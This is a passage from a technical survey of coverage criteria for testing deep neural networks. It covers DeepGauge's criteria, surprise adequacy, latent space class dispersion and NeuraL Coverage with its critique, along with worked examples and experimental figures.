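Increasing k makes the criterion harder to satisfy, but it also lowers the maximum score a small test suite can reach. Each test covers at most one section per neuron, so the score for m tests can't exceed m/k. With 5,000 images and k = 10,000, the maximum score is 50%, however varied the images are.

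ReLU neurons can limit boundary coverage. A ReLU neuron that was inactive for some training input has a minimum of 0, and no test can push it lower. If every neuron is like this, boundary coverage can't exceed 50% and is always exactly half of strong activation coverage, so the two criteria carry the same information. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) reported figures that fit this pattern for the steering network Dave-2. Boundary coverage was 0.51% and strong activation coverage was 1.03% on the standard test set, and they rose to 6.60% and 13.21% after three batches of altered images were added.

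### The most active neurons

The other two criteria in *DeepGauge* compare neurons within a layer. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one test:

TKNC(T, k) = |{neurons in their layer's top k for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

A larger k makes top-k coverage easier to satisfy. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, Ma and colleagues measured coverage of 49.3% on LeNet-5 at k = 1, 63.8% at k = 2 and 72.4% at k = 3. In the alarm network, h1 is the most active hidden neuron on (1, −1) and h2 is on (−1, 1), so the two tests also reach 100% top-1 coverage of the hidden layer. Unlike k-multisection coverage, top-k coverage is sensitive to rescaling, since amplifying one neuron can change which neuron is most active.

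Top-k neuron patterns record which neurons were on top together. For each test, the tester lists the set of k most active neurons in every layer, from layer 1 to layer l, and counts the different lists:

TKNPat(T, k) = |{(topₖ(x, 1), …, topₖ(x, l)) : x ∈ T}|

This count has no fixed total, and it soon approaches the number of images tested. The 10,000 MNIST images produced 1,136 patterns on LeNet-5 at k = 1, but 6,947 at k = 2 and 9,684 at k = 3. On ResNet-50, a photograph classifier with 176 layers, 5,000 images already produced 4,999 patterns at k = 1. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) compares a standard test set of small photographs with suites made by slightly altering 100 of them. At k = 10, every input in every suite had its own pattern, so the count no longer distinguished varied photographs from near-copies.

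### The DeepGauge experiment

Ma and colleagues tested their criteria on three LeNet digit classifiers with 52 to 268 neurons, and on two much larger networks for ImageNet photographs, VGG-19 with 16,168 neurons and ResNet-50 with 94,059. They used the full MNIST test set and 5,000 ImageNet images. To each they added an equally large set of adversarial examples, made with one of four attack methods:

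- FGSM changes all the pixels in a single step, in the direction that increases the network's error.
- BIM takes many smaller steps of the same kind.
- JSMA alters a few pixels to steer the network towards a chosen wrong class.
- CW searches for a very small change that still causes an error.

JSMA wouldn't run on the two ImageNet networks. The table gives results for two of the networks, each with the attack that raised its boundary coverage most.

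| Criterion | LeNet-4, test images | LeNet-4, JSMA added | ResNet-50, test images | ResNet-50, BIM added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-multisection, k = 1,000 | 70.4% | 77.7% | 43.0% | 47.8% |
| K-multisection, k = 10,000 | 39.7% | 52.3% | 22.8% | 29.6% |
| Neuron boundary | 9.1% | 16.2% | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Strong neuron activation | 13.5% | 27.7% | 4.7% | 13.1% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 62.2% | 66.2% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
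| Top-1 patterns | 787 | 1,395 | 4,999 | 9,998 |

(The paper calls the rise from 4.1% to 11.5% an increase of 280%. It is a 2.8-fold rise, or an increase of 180%.)

When Ma and colleagues added the same images, *DeepXplore*'s neuron coverage barely changed at any of four thresholds. They concluded that the new criteria can detect differences between ordinary and adversarial inputs that neuron coverage misses, and that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects.

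The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, because each enlarged suite has twice as many images and none of these scores can fall when tests are added. Ma and colleagues didn't add an equal number of ordinary images for comparison. For k-multisection coverage, size may explain much of the gain. On ResNet-50 at k = 10,000, the three attacks raised the score from 22.8% to 29.3%, 29.6% and 29.4%, as one would expect if the number of images mattered more than their kind. Size can't fully explain the boundary coverage scores, because the same three attacks added equal numbers of images but gave 6.9%, 11.5% and 4.7%.

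Adding 10,000 CW adversarial images left strong activation coverage unchanged on LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, at 13.5% and 14.9%. Inputs built to cause errors with tiny changes don't need to push any neuron beyond its training maximum, so a tester who looked only for extreme activations would have no reason to keep such inputs.

Each neuron's range also depends on just two extreme values, and a single odd training image can set either of them. Ma and colleagues widened the range by one standard deviation at each end. Strong activation coverage of LeNet-4 dropped from 13.5% to 0.7% on the ordinary test images, and from 27.7% to 2.0% with the JSMA images. Most of the neurons that had counted as covered had therefore exceeded their training maximum by no more than one standard deviation.

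### Surprise adequacy

All these criteria give little information about a single input. Kim and colleagues point out that one image always covers 1/k of the sections if every neuron stays within its range, whether the image is routine or strange. If some neurons go beyond their range, the score doesn't reflect how far. Their alternative, surprise adequacy, measures how much each input's activation trace differs from the traces of the training data. They argue that good tests should range from familiar inputs to very unfamiliar but still relevant ones.

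There are three main ways to calculate the number. In a classifier, each usually compares the input only with training inputs for which the network gives the same answer. If the network misreads a 7 as a 1, how surprising the image is depends on the training images it reads as 1s.

**Likelihood.** This version estimates how densely the training traces lie around the new one. It places a small bell-shaped bump on every training trace and averages the heights of all the bumps at the new trace. Writing α(x) for the trace of input x and K for the bump, whose width a matrix H sets:

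f(x) = (1 / |T|) Σᵢ K_H(α(x) − α(xᵢ))

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

Here T is the training data, and the sum runs over its inputs xᵢ. The minus sign gives rare traces high scores. With natural logarithms, a density of 0.1 gives a surprise of 2.3 and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9. The method also works for networks that output a number, such as a steering angle.

**Distance ratio.** For classifiers, Kim and colleagues also measure distances between traces. They find the training input xₐ that is closest to x among those with the same predicted class, then the training input x_b that is closest to xₐ among those with any other predicted class:

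DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(xₐ)‖ / ‖α(xₐ) − α(x_b)‖

Suppose the chosen layer of a digit classifier has two neurons, and the training data consists of a 1 with trace (1, 1), a 7 with trace (5, 1) and a 0 with trace (1, 9). The network reads a new image as a 7, and its trace is (5, 3). The new trace is 2 away from the training 7. The training 7 is 4 away from its nearest neighbour in another class, the 1. The surprise is the first distance divided by the second, 2/4 = 0.5. Because of the division, the same distance from the training 7 would give a higher surprise if the classes were closer together.

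**Mahalanobis distance.** Both versions above compare each new input with many stored traces, which is slow for large training sets. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, needed something faster for a network at Hyundai that labels every pixel of a road scene. They summarised the training traces by their mean μ and covariance matrix S, which records how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together:

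MDSA(x) = √((α(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (α(x) − μ))

For two uncorrelated neurons with mean 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, the trace (4, 0) has a surprise of 2, since it is two standard deviations out. The trace (0, 4) is just as far from the mean in a straight line but has a surprise of 4, because the second neuron seldom varies that much. (The 2023 article discussed below prints the formula without the inverse of the matrix, which would give variable neurons more weight instead of less.)

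The summary works well if the training traces form a single cloud. If they form two separate clusters, the mean lies in the gap between them, and a trace at the mean has zero surprise even though nothing like it occurred in training. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) describes a remedy: split the traces by predicted class or with a clustering algorithm, then calculate a separate distance for each group.

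Kim and colleagues found that accuracy was lower on the more surprising of the ordinary test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They also used surprise scores to separate adversarial examples from ordinary test images. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. With the distance ratio over all neurons, this area was 97% to 99% on MNIST and 72% to 93% on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack.

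### Turning surprise into coverage

To get a coverage score from these numbers, the tester chooses a lower limit L and an upper limit U and divides the interval between them into n equal buckets. Surprise coverage is the share of buckets that contain the score of at least one test:

SC(X) = |{buckets i : SA(x) is in bucket i for some x ∈ X}| / n

bucket i = (L + (i − 1)(U − L)/n, L + i(U − L)/n]

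After this step, a score no longer corresponds to a particular behaviour. In the digit example, suppose the network reads a second image, with trace (5, 9), as a 0. It is 4 away from the training 0, which is 8 away from the training 1, so its surprise is 4/8 = 0.5, the same as for the 7. For MNIST, Kim and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 2 into 1,000 buckets. Both images fall in the 250th bucket, so once a tester has run the first, the second adds nothing to the score. Yet the network gives them different answers, and one answer could be wrong and the other right. Their traces are also further from each other than either is from the training image it was compared with.

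A suite needs only one image per bucket for full coverage, so a thousand images of a single digit could in principle reach 100% if their scores fell in every bucket. Bucket coverage indicates how widely a suite ranges from familiar to unfamiliar inputs. A tester who wants variety among equally unfamiliar inputs has to measure it some other way.

Surprise coverage rose when Kim and colleagues added 1,000 images from each of five attacks in turn (two were variants of BIM) to the MNIST test set. Coverage based on the distance ratio rose from 46.0% to 72.3%, and coverage based on likelihood from 29.5% to 62.0%, while neuron coverage rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%. They describe surprise coverage as correlated with the *DeepGauge* criteria because those rose too. But all of the scores are monotonic, meaning that added inputs can't lower them, so they would have risen together to some extent whatever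 the tests had in common.

### Layer, limits and buckets

A tester has to make three choices before calculating surprise coverage. The layer matters because an adversarial image may look strange to one layer and ordinary to another. Here is how well likelihood-based surprise separated adversarial images from ordinary ones in the 2018 experiments:

| Network and attack | First layer | Best layer | Deepest hidden layer |
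|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CW | 99.5% | 99.6% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 72.9% | 93.3% | 59.3% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM-B | 63.3% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The 38% means that CW images tended to look less surprising than ordinary ones in the deepest layer. The distance ratio was steadier on MNIST, reaching at least 97% for every layer and attack. In a larger set of experiments, *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023) found that the deepest layer gave the best separation in only 17 of 57 cases. The best layer depends on the attack, so a tester can't identify it in advance for unknown kinds of fault.

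The upper limit is necessary because surprise has no natural maximum. A traffic sign may have an extremely high surprise value for a classifier of animals, but it isn't a useful test. The choice of limit is a matter of judgement, and it changes the score. If a suite fills every bucket between 0 and 1 and none above, its coverage is 100% with an upper limit of 1 and 50% with an upper limit of 2. The number of buckets has the same effect as k in k-multisection coverage, since m tests can fill at most m buckets.

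Kim and colleagues set the limits by hand for each network. In 2018 they fixed the lower limit at 0. This suits distances but not likelihoods, because a probability density can exceed 1, and its negative logarithm is then below 0. The most familiar inputs could therefore fall outside every bucket. The 2023 article corrects this by letting the tester choose the lower limit. For Chauffeur, another steering network, the limits changed from 0 and 5 to −70 and 0, while the layer and number of buckets stayed the same. Coverage of the standard test set was 48.9% in the first paper and 47.2% in the second, but these similar percentages are for ranges that don't overlap.

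### Faster and more stable versions

In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) rewrote the original code without changing what it calculates. Scoring the MNIST test set with the distance ratio took 4 seconds on their desktop computer, down from 2 minutes 12 seconds. They also found that a random third of the training data was enough to detect adversarial images almost as well as the full set.

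More worryingly, Weiss and colleagues found that results can depend on a network's random starting weights. When they trained the same MNIST network 100 times with different starting weights, the area under the ROC curve for adversarial images ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 with likelihood-based surprise, but varied by only 0.02 with the distance ratio. A likelihood result from one trained network may therefore partly reflect chance, and they recommend averaging over several networks.

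The likelihood calculation can also fail when some neurons hardly vary or vary almost in step. Weiss and Tonella made it more robust by keeping only the neurons that vary most and adding a small number to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. In the rare cases where it still fails, their code returns a surprise of 0. This avoids a crash, but it makes a failed calculation look like an ordinary result.

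The distance ratio's main computational demand is memory. Weiss and Tonella calculate that scoring MNIST images in parallel batches, using traces of 1,600 neurons, could need more than 98 gigabytes at its peak. The Mahalanobis version avoids storing the training traces, but its covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of neurons. For all 94,059 neurons of ResNet-50, one matrix would take about 35 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* notes that the per-class version needs one for every class. In practice, testers have to choose a layer, even without a good reason to prefer one.

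With a single layer, the Mahalanobis version is by far the fastest. When Kim and colleagues timed all three on MNIST in 2023, including the time to collect the traces, Mahalanobis took 8 seconds, compared with 84 for likelihood and 494 for the distance ratio. They recommend it as the default. However, the three versions don't always agree on which inputs are surprising. On a set of house-number photographs, their rankings of the same inputs had correlations of 0.85 to 0.94, but on CIFAR-10 the distance ratio's ranking had a correlation of only 0.10 with likelihood and 0.23 with Mahalanobis.

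The 2023 article also weakens one of the earlier results. In 2018, Kim and colleagues retrained the MNIST network on 100 FGSM images, chosen either from the least surprising quarter of the range of surprise or from the whole range. Accuracy on FGSM images was 15.6% with images from the lowest quarter and 28.7% with images from the whole range, which suggested that more varied surprise improves training data. In the 2023 article, the figures were 24.6% and 28.9%, a much smaller difference.

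*Corner case data description and detection* (2021) proposes three changes to the distance ratio for spotting unusual inputs, and *MetaSel* (2025) still includes all three versions of surprise in its experiments on selecting tests. Testers may not have the training data that surprise scores require, so Kim and Yoo, in *DANDI* (2025), substitute images from a generative model. They report that the resulting scores prioritise inputs as effectively as scores based on the training data.

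### Latent space class dispersion

Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, object that the distance ratio can give nearly equal scores to two images of the same class when the network gets one right and the other wrong. Their measure is simpler. For each class i, they average the training traces in the last layer before the final probabilities to find a centre cᵢ. They then take the mean distance of the test images from the centre of their true class, and average over the N classes:

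LSCDᵢ = mean of ‖α(x) − cᵢ‖ over the test images x of class i

LSCD = (1 / N) Σᵢ LSCDᵢ

Because the true class is used, a 7 that the network misclassifies is compared with the 7s, and it will usually be far from their centre. Every test image also needs a label, which surprise adequacy doesn't require.

This is a measure of test quality more than a coverage criterion, since it has no list of items to exercise and no maximum. It also isn't monotonic. If a suite's only image of a 7 is at a distance of 2 from the centre, the score for that class is 2, and adding a second 7 at the centre lowers it to 1. Testers also can't compare scores between networks, since the standard test sets scored 25.3 for handwritten digits, 6.1 for house numbers and 55.7 for traffic signs.

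Vekariya and colleagues compared these test sets with images altered until the network misclassified nearly all of them. Dispersion rose in every case. Surprise coverage fell from 0.62 to 0.53 on the house numbers, which they attribute to outliers in the training data. The altered house-number suites were also little more than half the size of the original, so there were fewer inputs to fill the buckets.

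For their main comparison, they trained 129 mutants with defects such as wrong labels or a poor learning rate. They defined a mutant's score as the share of tests on which it disagreed with the original network. Dispersion had an average correlation of 0.874 with this score, compared with 0.251 for surprise coverage based on the distance ratio. It was also about 36 times faster to calculate, taking under 3 minutes for all the mutants. They suggest using it as a replacement for mutation testing that takes little compute.

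Accuracy did better still, with a correlation of −0.954. This is nearly automatic on an ordinary test set, because when the original network is right about almost every image, a mutant disagrees with it on roughly the images the mutant gets wrong. The same effect probably explains much of dispersion's correlation, since dispersion grows as images get further from their true class. Each mutant also had its own dispersion value, so the result may reflect the damage to each mutant more than the quality of the tests. Speed isn't a reason to prefer dispersion, since accuracy needs the same labels and no activations. Vekariya and colleagues didn't compare dispersion with the Mahalanobis version of surprise, which already replaces the stored training traces with a mean and a measure of spread.

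## What properties should a coverage criterion for neural networks have?

Researchers have mostly designed coverage criteria one at a time, each to repair a weakness in an earlier one. Yuanyuan Yuan, Qi Pang and Shuai Wang took a different route in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. They listed eight properties that a criterion for neural networks should have, then designed a criterion with all eight, which they named NeuraL Coverage, or NLC. In a 2026 critique, Kim and colleagues replied that NLC lacks more basic properties and doesn't qualify as a coverage criterion at all. (Two of these critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had earlier helped to design surprise adequacy.)

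### Eight requirements

| A criterion should | Reason |
|---|---|
| describe each neuron's continuous output | A line of code either runs or doesn't, but an activation can take any value, and a threshold discards most of that information. |
| measure how neurons vary together | Neurons in a layer process features jointly, and a neuron below the threshold can still affect the answer. |
| analyse how a layer's outputs are distributed | Two networks can have the same range of outputs but arrange them differently within it. |
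| take density into account | Outputs form clusters, and an unusual input may fall between them while staying inside every neuron's range. |
| be able to use training data | Training fits the network to this data, so the data shows how the network normally works. |
| run as matrix operations | Modern software and graphics processors do these very quickly. |
| update cheaply | Test generators add inputs a few at a time. |
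| need no settings from the user | Scores depend heavily on the settings, and there is little guidance on choosing them. |

Yuan and colleagues support several of these reasons with measurements. To test the one about distributions, they trained the same small network, with two neurons in its last layer, as part of three models of handwritten digits. One model generated digits, one generated whichever digit the user requested, and one classified them. The two generators had the same range of outputs, but the outputs for different digits formed separate regions in the first and overlapped in the second. K-multisection coverage, which divides up each neuron's range, would hardly reflect this difference.

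They also found that existing tools spent over 80% of their testing time calculating coverage, and that rewriting the calculations as matrix operations made them over 100 times faster.

By their assessment, none of twelve earlier criteria fully meets any of the requirements on continuous outputs, correlation, distribution or density. NLC meets all eight requirements, but this is less impressive because the same people wrote the requirements and designed NLC.

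The list also omits some older requirements. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, set out axioms for software criteria and found that only two of the five criteria she examined satisfied them all. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland state two such principles: a suite containing every possible input is adequate under any criterion, and adding tests to an adequate suite can't make it inadequate. The eight requirements don't guarantee either principle.

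### From variance to a network score

NLC starts from the variance of a neuron's activation, which measures how widely the activation spreads around its average. With o for the activation and E for the average over all tests:

σ² = E[(o − E[o])²]

If two tests produce activations of 10 and −10, the average is 0 and the variance is 100. If every test produces the same activation, the variance is 0.

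For two neurons, the corresponding quantity is their covariance:

Cᵢⱼ = E[(nᵢ − E[nᵢ])(nⱼ − E[nⱼ])]

It is positive if the neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For a layer of m neurons, these numbers fill an m × m covariance matrix C, with each neuron's variance on the diagonal. The layer's score is the average size of the entries, ignoring their signs, and the network's score is the sum over its layers:

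NLC(layer) = (1 / m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |Cᵢⱼ|

NLC = Σ NLC(layer)

NLC recalculates its covariance matrix as tests arrive, whereas the Mahalanobis version of surprise adequacy keeps the training data's matrix fixed. A tester can start NLC from the training data's matrix and report how much the tests add to the score.

The tester doesn't have to revisit old tests to do this. If A is the existing set of tests, B is a new batch, and μ stands for a set's average activations, the combined matrix is

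C = (|A| C_A + |B| C_B) / (|A| + |B|) + |A| |B| (μ_A − μ_B)(μ_A − μ_B)ᵀ / (|A| + |B|)²

The first part averages the spread within the two sets, and the second adds the spread between their averages. Storage is a bigger concern. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Antidote or Placebo?* that it grows with the square of each layer's width, so one layer of 10,000 neurons needs 100 million entries.

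In the two-neuron alarm network, neither of the tests (1, −1) and (−1, 1) sets off the alarm. Their hidden activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each hidden neuron has a variance of 0.25 and their covariance is −0.25, so the absolute values of the four entries in the covariance matrix add up to 1, and the hidden layer scores 0.25. The output neuron adds nothing to the score because its value is −0.5 for both tests.

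### How NLC performed

Nobody knows how much of all possible diversity a test suite contains, so Yuan and colleagues built suites whose order they considered obvious. They compared a standard test set with two suites made by adding faint random noise to just 100 of its images. One noisy suite was the same size as the test set and the other was ten times as large. They expected the test set to score highest, followed by the larger noisy suite. These are the results for ResNet50, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, measured as increases over the coverage that the training data had already reached:

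| Criterion | Test set | Noisy copies, ten times the size | Noisy copies, same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 2.15% | 4.54% | 2.52% |
| K-multisection, k = 100 | 8.52% | 28.37% | 26.96% |
| Strong neuron activation | 0% | 2.62% | 0.97% |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The three older criteria gave the largest suite the highest score. NLC produced the expected order here, and also for two other image classifiers, a larger set of photographs (ImageNet) and a network that classifies film reviews. This is an advantage over criteria whose scores rise mainly with the number of tests. The advantage comes from using averages, because adding similar inputs doesn't widen the spread.

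The same was true of BigGAN, a network that generates images. With the CIFAR-10 version, 3,200 inputs drawn from all the classes scored 654, while 16,000 inputs from only half the classes scored 281.

Adversarial examples also raised NLC. The ordinary test images added 1.0 to ResNet50's score, while images from the CW attack added 2.4 and images from PGD, an attack that takes repeated small steps to increase the network's error, added 22.9. Boundary coverage and strong activation coverage rose as well, so Yuan and colleagues ran a control. They altered 1,000 test images in the same way without changing the network's answers, and expected these to score above zero but below the full test set. The NLC scores always fell in that range. The two older criteria scored the CW versions above the full test set and the PGD versions at zero, which suggests that their scores had risen because of the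 alterations and not because of wrong answers.

Finally, they used NLC for coverage-guided fuzzing, which repeatedly alters inputs and keeps those that raise coverage. On ImageNet, ResNet50 misclassified 9,975 of the 10,000 images produced with NLC, compared with 6,448 of 10,000 produced by random alterations and 3,309 of 4,157 produced with neuron coverage. The NLC images also scored as more natural on two standard measures, and ResNet50's wrong answers on them covered 732 classes, compared with 595 for random alterations.

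Kim and colleagues consider this fuzzing study properly designed, and it is probably the best evidence for NLC. But the random baseline also skipped the check that limits how much each alteration can change an image, so guidance wasn't the only difference. The check compares an image only with the image it was made from, which may already have been altered, so changes could build up until the original label no longer fitted. Some of the "wrong" answers might then be reasonable.

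NLC was quick to calculate, taking 4.4 seconds for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 2.3 seconds for neuron coverage and 432.5 seconds for surprise coverage with the distance ratio.

### Adding tests can lower the score

NLC is not monotonic, because adding tests to a suite can lower the score. Kim and colleagues start their critique with a single neuron and two tests that give it activations of 10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers the variance, and so the NLC score, to 62.5, even though the new tests might be interesting borderline cases.

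Variance is also a problem because it is highest when tests sit at the extremes. For a neuron that ranges from 0 to 10, eleven tests with activations of 0, 1, 2, ..., 10 have a variance of 10, while two tests at 0 and 10 have a variance of 25. K-multisection coverage with five sections would give the eleven tests 100% and the two tests 40%, which is closer to what most testers mean by coverage.

In the alarm network, adding the missing alarm input lowers the hidden layer's score:

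| Tests | Hidden layer | Output neuron | Total NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Adding (1, 1) | 0.167 | 0.222 | 0.389 |
| All four inputs | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Only (1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

The total rises when the alarm input is added, because the output neuron then varies. But including the output doesn't solve the problem, because a suite of every possible input has a total of 0.625, half that of a suite containing only the two most extreme inputs. This contradicts the principle in the Maryland notes that a suite of all possible inputs is adequate under any criterion.

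Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, so they update the score only when it rises and leave out any input that would lower it. Ren and colleagues treat this version as a separate criterion, NLC+. The score can no longer fall during a run, but it now depends on the order of the tests. If 10 and −10 come first, the tester discards 5 and −5 and reports 100. If 5 and −5 come first, all four tests stay in and the score is 62.5.

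The same problem arises with the alarm network if the tester applies the rule to the hidden layer. When the alarm input comes last, the tester discards it and reports a score of 0.25. When it comes first, all three tests count and the score is only 0.167.

Kim and colleagues tested whether input order matters in practice by shuffling standard test sets 20 times for each of three image classifiers. The gap between the highest and lowest NLC was 0.84% to 4.22% of the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. Without shuffling, the score never changed. A 10% swing is too small to affect a comparison like 1.03 against 0.05, but it could easily change which of two good suites scores higher. In the experiment with the ImageNet version of BigGAN, for example, halving the number of inputs per class lowered NLC by only 8%.

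### No upper limit, and one dominant layer

NLC can grow without limit, so it can't give the percentage of testing completed. Yuan and colleagues accept this, arguing that a maximum would be misleading because nobody can yet eliminate wrong predictions. They advise developers to push the score as high as they can, and suggest that when the variance stops rising, the tests have covered nearly all of the network's behaviour. The alarm network's hidden layer is a counterexample to that suggestion, because the two silent tests already reach its highest possible score, 0.25.

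Zhu and colleagues observe that any measurement becomes a stopping rule once the tester picks a minimum score. NLC has no obvious minimum to pick. The same CIFAR-10 test images added 1.03 to the NLC score of the image classifier ResNet50 and 403.95 to that of VGG16, and a tester can't tell from either number how much testing remains.

One layer can also dominate the NLC score, because variance grows with the square of the activations. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer supplied over 89% of NLC for every network and dataset they tried. Suppose we multiply the weights into both hidden neurons of the alarm network by 10 and divide the weights out of them by 10. The network's answers stay the same, but the hidden layer's score for the two silent tests goes from 0.25 to 25. Although NLC has no threshold to choose, it is as sensitive to arbitrary scale as neuron coverage with a positive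 threshold.

Dividing by m² also affects the balance between layers. A layer of ten unrelated neurons that each have a variance of 1 scores 0.1, while a layer of a thousand such neurons scores 0.001.

Kim and colleagues concede that concentrating on the last layer may be sensible, since deeper layers represent more meaningful features. But NLC's designers meant it to combine information from all the layers. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting coverage for each layer separately, much as software tools report it for each file. The drawback is that one test suite may score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, so the scores don't show which is better overall.

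### Would the determinant be better?

Adding up the entries of a covariance matrix loses much of what the matrix contains. Kim and colleagues give two examples for three neurons:

```
4 1 0        4 0 2
1 4 1        0 4 0
0 1 4        2 0 4
```

In the left-hand matrix, the second neuron varies with both of the others. In the right-hand one, it varies with neither, while the first and third vary together. The absolute values add up to 16 in both matrices, so NLC is the same. Because the matrix is symmetric, the sum also counts each covariance twice but each variance only once.

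The critics suggest replacing the sum with the determinant, which is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one of the main directions in which the activations spread, so the determinant reflects the volume they fill. The determinant is 56 for the left-hand matrix and 48 for the right-hand one.

The determinant works well on the alarm network's hidden layer. It is 0 for the two silent tests, because two points lie on a line and a line has no area. Adding the alarm input raises it to 0.037, and using all four inputs raises it to 0.0625. It is also 0 for the two extreme inputs alone, which had the highest NLC.

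The score is always 0 when there are no more tests than neurons, so a layer of 1,000 neurons needs at least 1,001 tests to score above 0. The score also stays at 0, however many tests there are, if one neuron never changes or two neurons always change in step. Large networks often have neurons like these, so a tester would have to find and remove them first.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the determinant does not address the more basic objections either. For a single neuron it equals the variance, so in their example it still falls from 100 to 62.5. It has no upper limit and takes longer to calculate than the sum. They also consider the trace, which adds up the variances but leaves out the covariances, and the largest eigenvalue, which measures the variance in only one direction.

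### Is there a correct ranking of test suites?

NLC's good results depend on the rankings that Yuan and colleagues assumed in advance. Kim and colleagues argue that, in choosing these rankings, Yuan and colleagues confused coverage with diversity in one experiment and with fault-finding in the other.

Diversity depends on how the tester measures it, so Kim and colleagues compared suites by their activations, using a measure that is 0 when two suites have identical average histograms. They made noisy copies of 100 images, as Yuan and colleagues had done, and measured the resulting suite's distance from the full test set. The distance averaged about 0.00006 when the images were picked at random, 0.00008 when they were chosen to represent 100 different clusters, and 0.011 when they came from a single cluster. By this measure, most noisy suites were nearly as varied as the full test set. The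 researchers also used a method that groups the CIFAR-10 test images into 40 clusters, and needed only 40 images to represent every cluster.

This shows that the ranking depends on the measure, but not that noisy copies are equally good tests. Two suites can have similar average activations even if one contains far fewer kinds of image, and 40 clusters is a coarse way to divide 10,000 photographs. Most testers would still prefer the original test set, and NLC also ranks it higher, which counts in NLC's favour.

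To test fault-finding, the critics reused the altered images from the control experiment, which leave the network's answers unchanged and were supposed to rank below the ordinary test set. They made 101 mutants, versions of a CIFAR-10 network with defects that imitate developers' mistakes. The ordinary tests detected 44 mutants and the altered ones detected 46. The alterations push images towards the decision boundary, where a slightly different network is more likely to give a different answer. Such tests could therefore help catch errors that appear when developers retrain a network.

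A difference of two mutants is small and indicates that the suites were about equally effective, not that the altered images were better. Kim and colleagues also say they altered the test set, but don't mention drawing a sample of 1,000 from it. If they altered all of it, their comparison differs from the original, in which the ordinary suite was ten times as large as the altered one. Still, the result casts doubt on a ranking that supposedly holds by construction.

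Their broader argument doesn't depend on these numbers. A test suite can be very diverse, or full of adversarial examples, and still leave out ordinary inputs, and coverage should reflect that omission. Anyone who requires a criterion to score adversarial suites above ordinary ones is judging it as a fault detector.

Kim and colleagues propose building a series of test suites, each containing all the tests in the one before. Each suite necessarily exercises at least as much as the previous one, so researchers can check how strongly a criterion responds to each addition. Kim and colleagues also recommend comparing criteria on many kinds of faults, including mutants.

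### Countable goals or a continuous score?

Kim and colleagues trace most of NLC's problems to two of the eight requirements, that a criterion describe continuous outputs precisely and that it need no settings. Without thresholds or sections, a criterion has no list of items to cover. With such a list, adding tests can't lower the score, their order doesn't matter, and the tester can see what is missing.

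A continuous score can have some of these advantages. The critics mention volume as a possible measure. For one neuron, a tester could mark everything within a distance of 1 from each activation and add up the length marked. Activations of 10 and −10 would score 4, and adding 5 and −5 would raise the score to 8, regardless of the order. But the tester has to choose the distance, so the score doesn't meet the requirement of having no settings, and volumes are very hard to calculate for hundreds of neurons at once.

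Countable goals have drawbacks too. Someone has to choose the thresholds or the number of sections, and once the score reaches 100%, it can't guide further testing. Surprise coverage, which uses buckets, is a compromise between the two approaches.

Guo and colleagues list NLC among several criteria that have moved towards continuous values, but tools still tend to count covered items. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that combines neuron coverage and its variants, surprise adequacy, boundary coverage and mutation scores. The toolkit's coverage measures report the proportion of items covered, and it doesn't include NLC. One toolkit's selection is only weak evidence of what testers prefer. It does show that they can work with settings, since users can adjust them in a configuration file or accept the defaults.

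A continuous score like NLC seems better suited to guiding a search for new inputs, where the program only has to compare how much two candidates spread the activations. Countable goals are more useful for deciding whether testing is finished, and they can still account for how neurons vary together, as two-way combinatorial coverage does. For the alarm network's two silent tests, two-way coverage identifies the missing states, whereas an NLC of 0.25 doesn't indicate which input to try next.

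## Can coverage follow the neurons that produce a decision?

Neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage and NLC all count a neuron whether or not it affects the network's answer. Suppose the alarm network had a third hidden neuron with an outgoing weight of 0. Full neuron coverage would require an input that activates this neuron, even though it can't change any answer. Trained networks seldom contain weights of exactly 0, but much of a network can be unimportant for a particular input. In one experiment in *NPC*, switching off about 87% of a digit classifier's neurons, chosen separately for each image, changed only 1.9% of its answers.

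This suggests concentrating on the neurons that matter, but ignoring the rest is risky. Like unreached code in aircraft software, a neuron with no influence on decisions about the training images could still have an unexpected effect when the input is unusual.

### Tracing an answer back through the layers

Importance-driven coverage and neuron path coverage both rely on layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for explaining individual answers. It takes the score of the class the network chose and divides it among the neurons one layer back, in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons before it, and continues back to the pixels. In a fully connected layer, the relevance of neuron j is

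Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼ wⱼₖ / (Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢₖ + ε)] Rₖ

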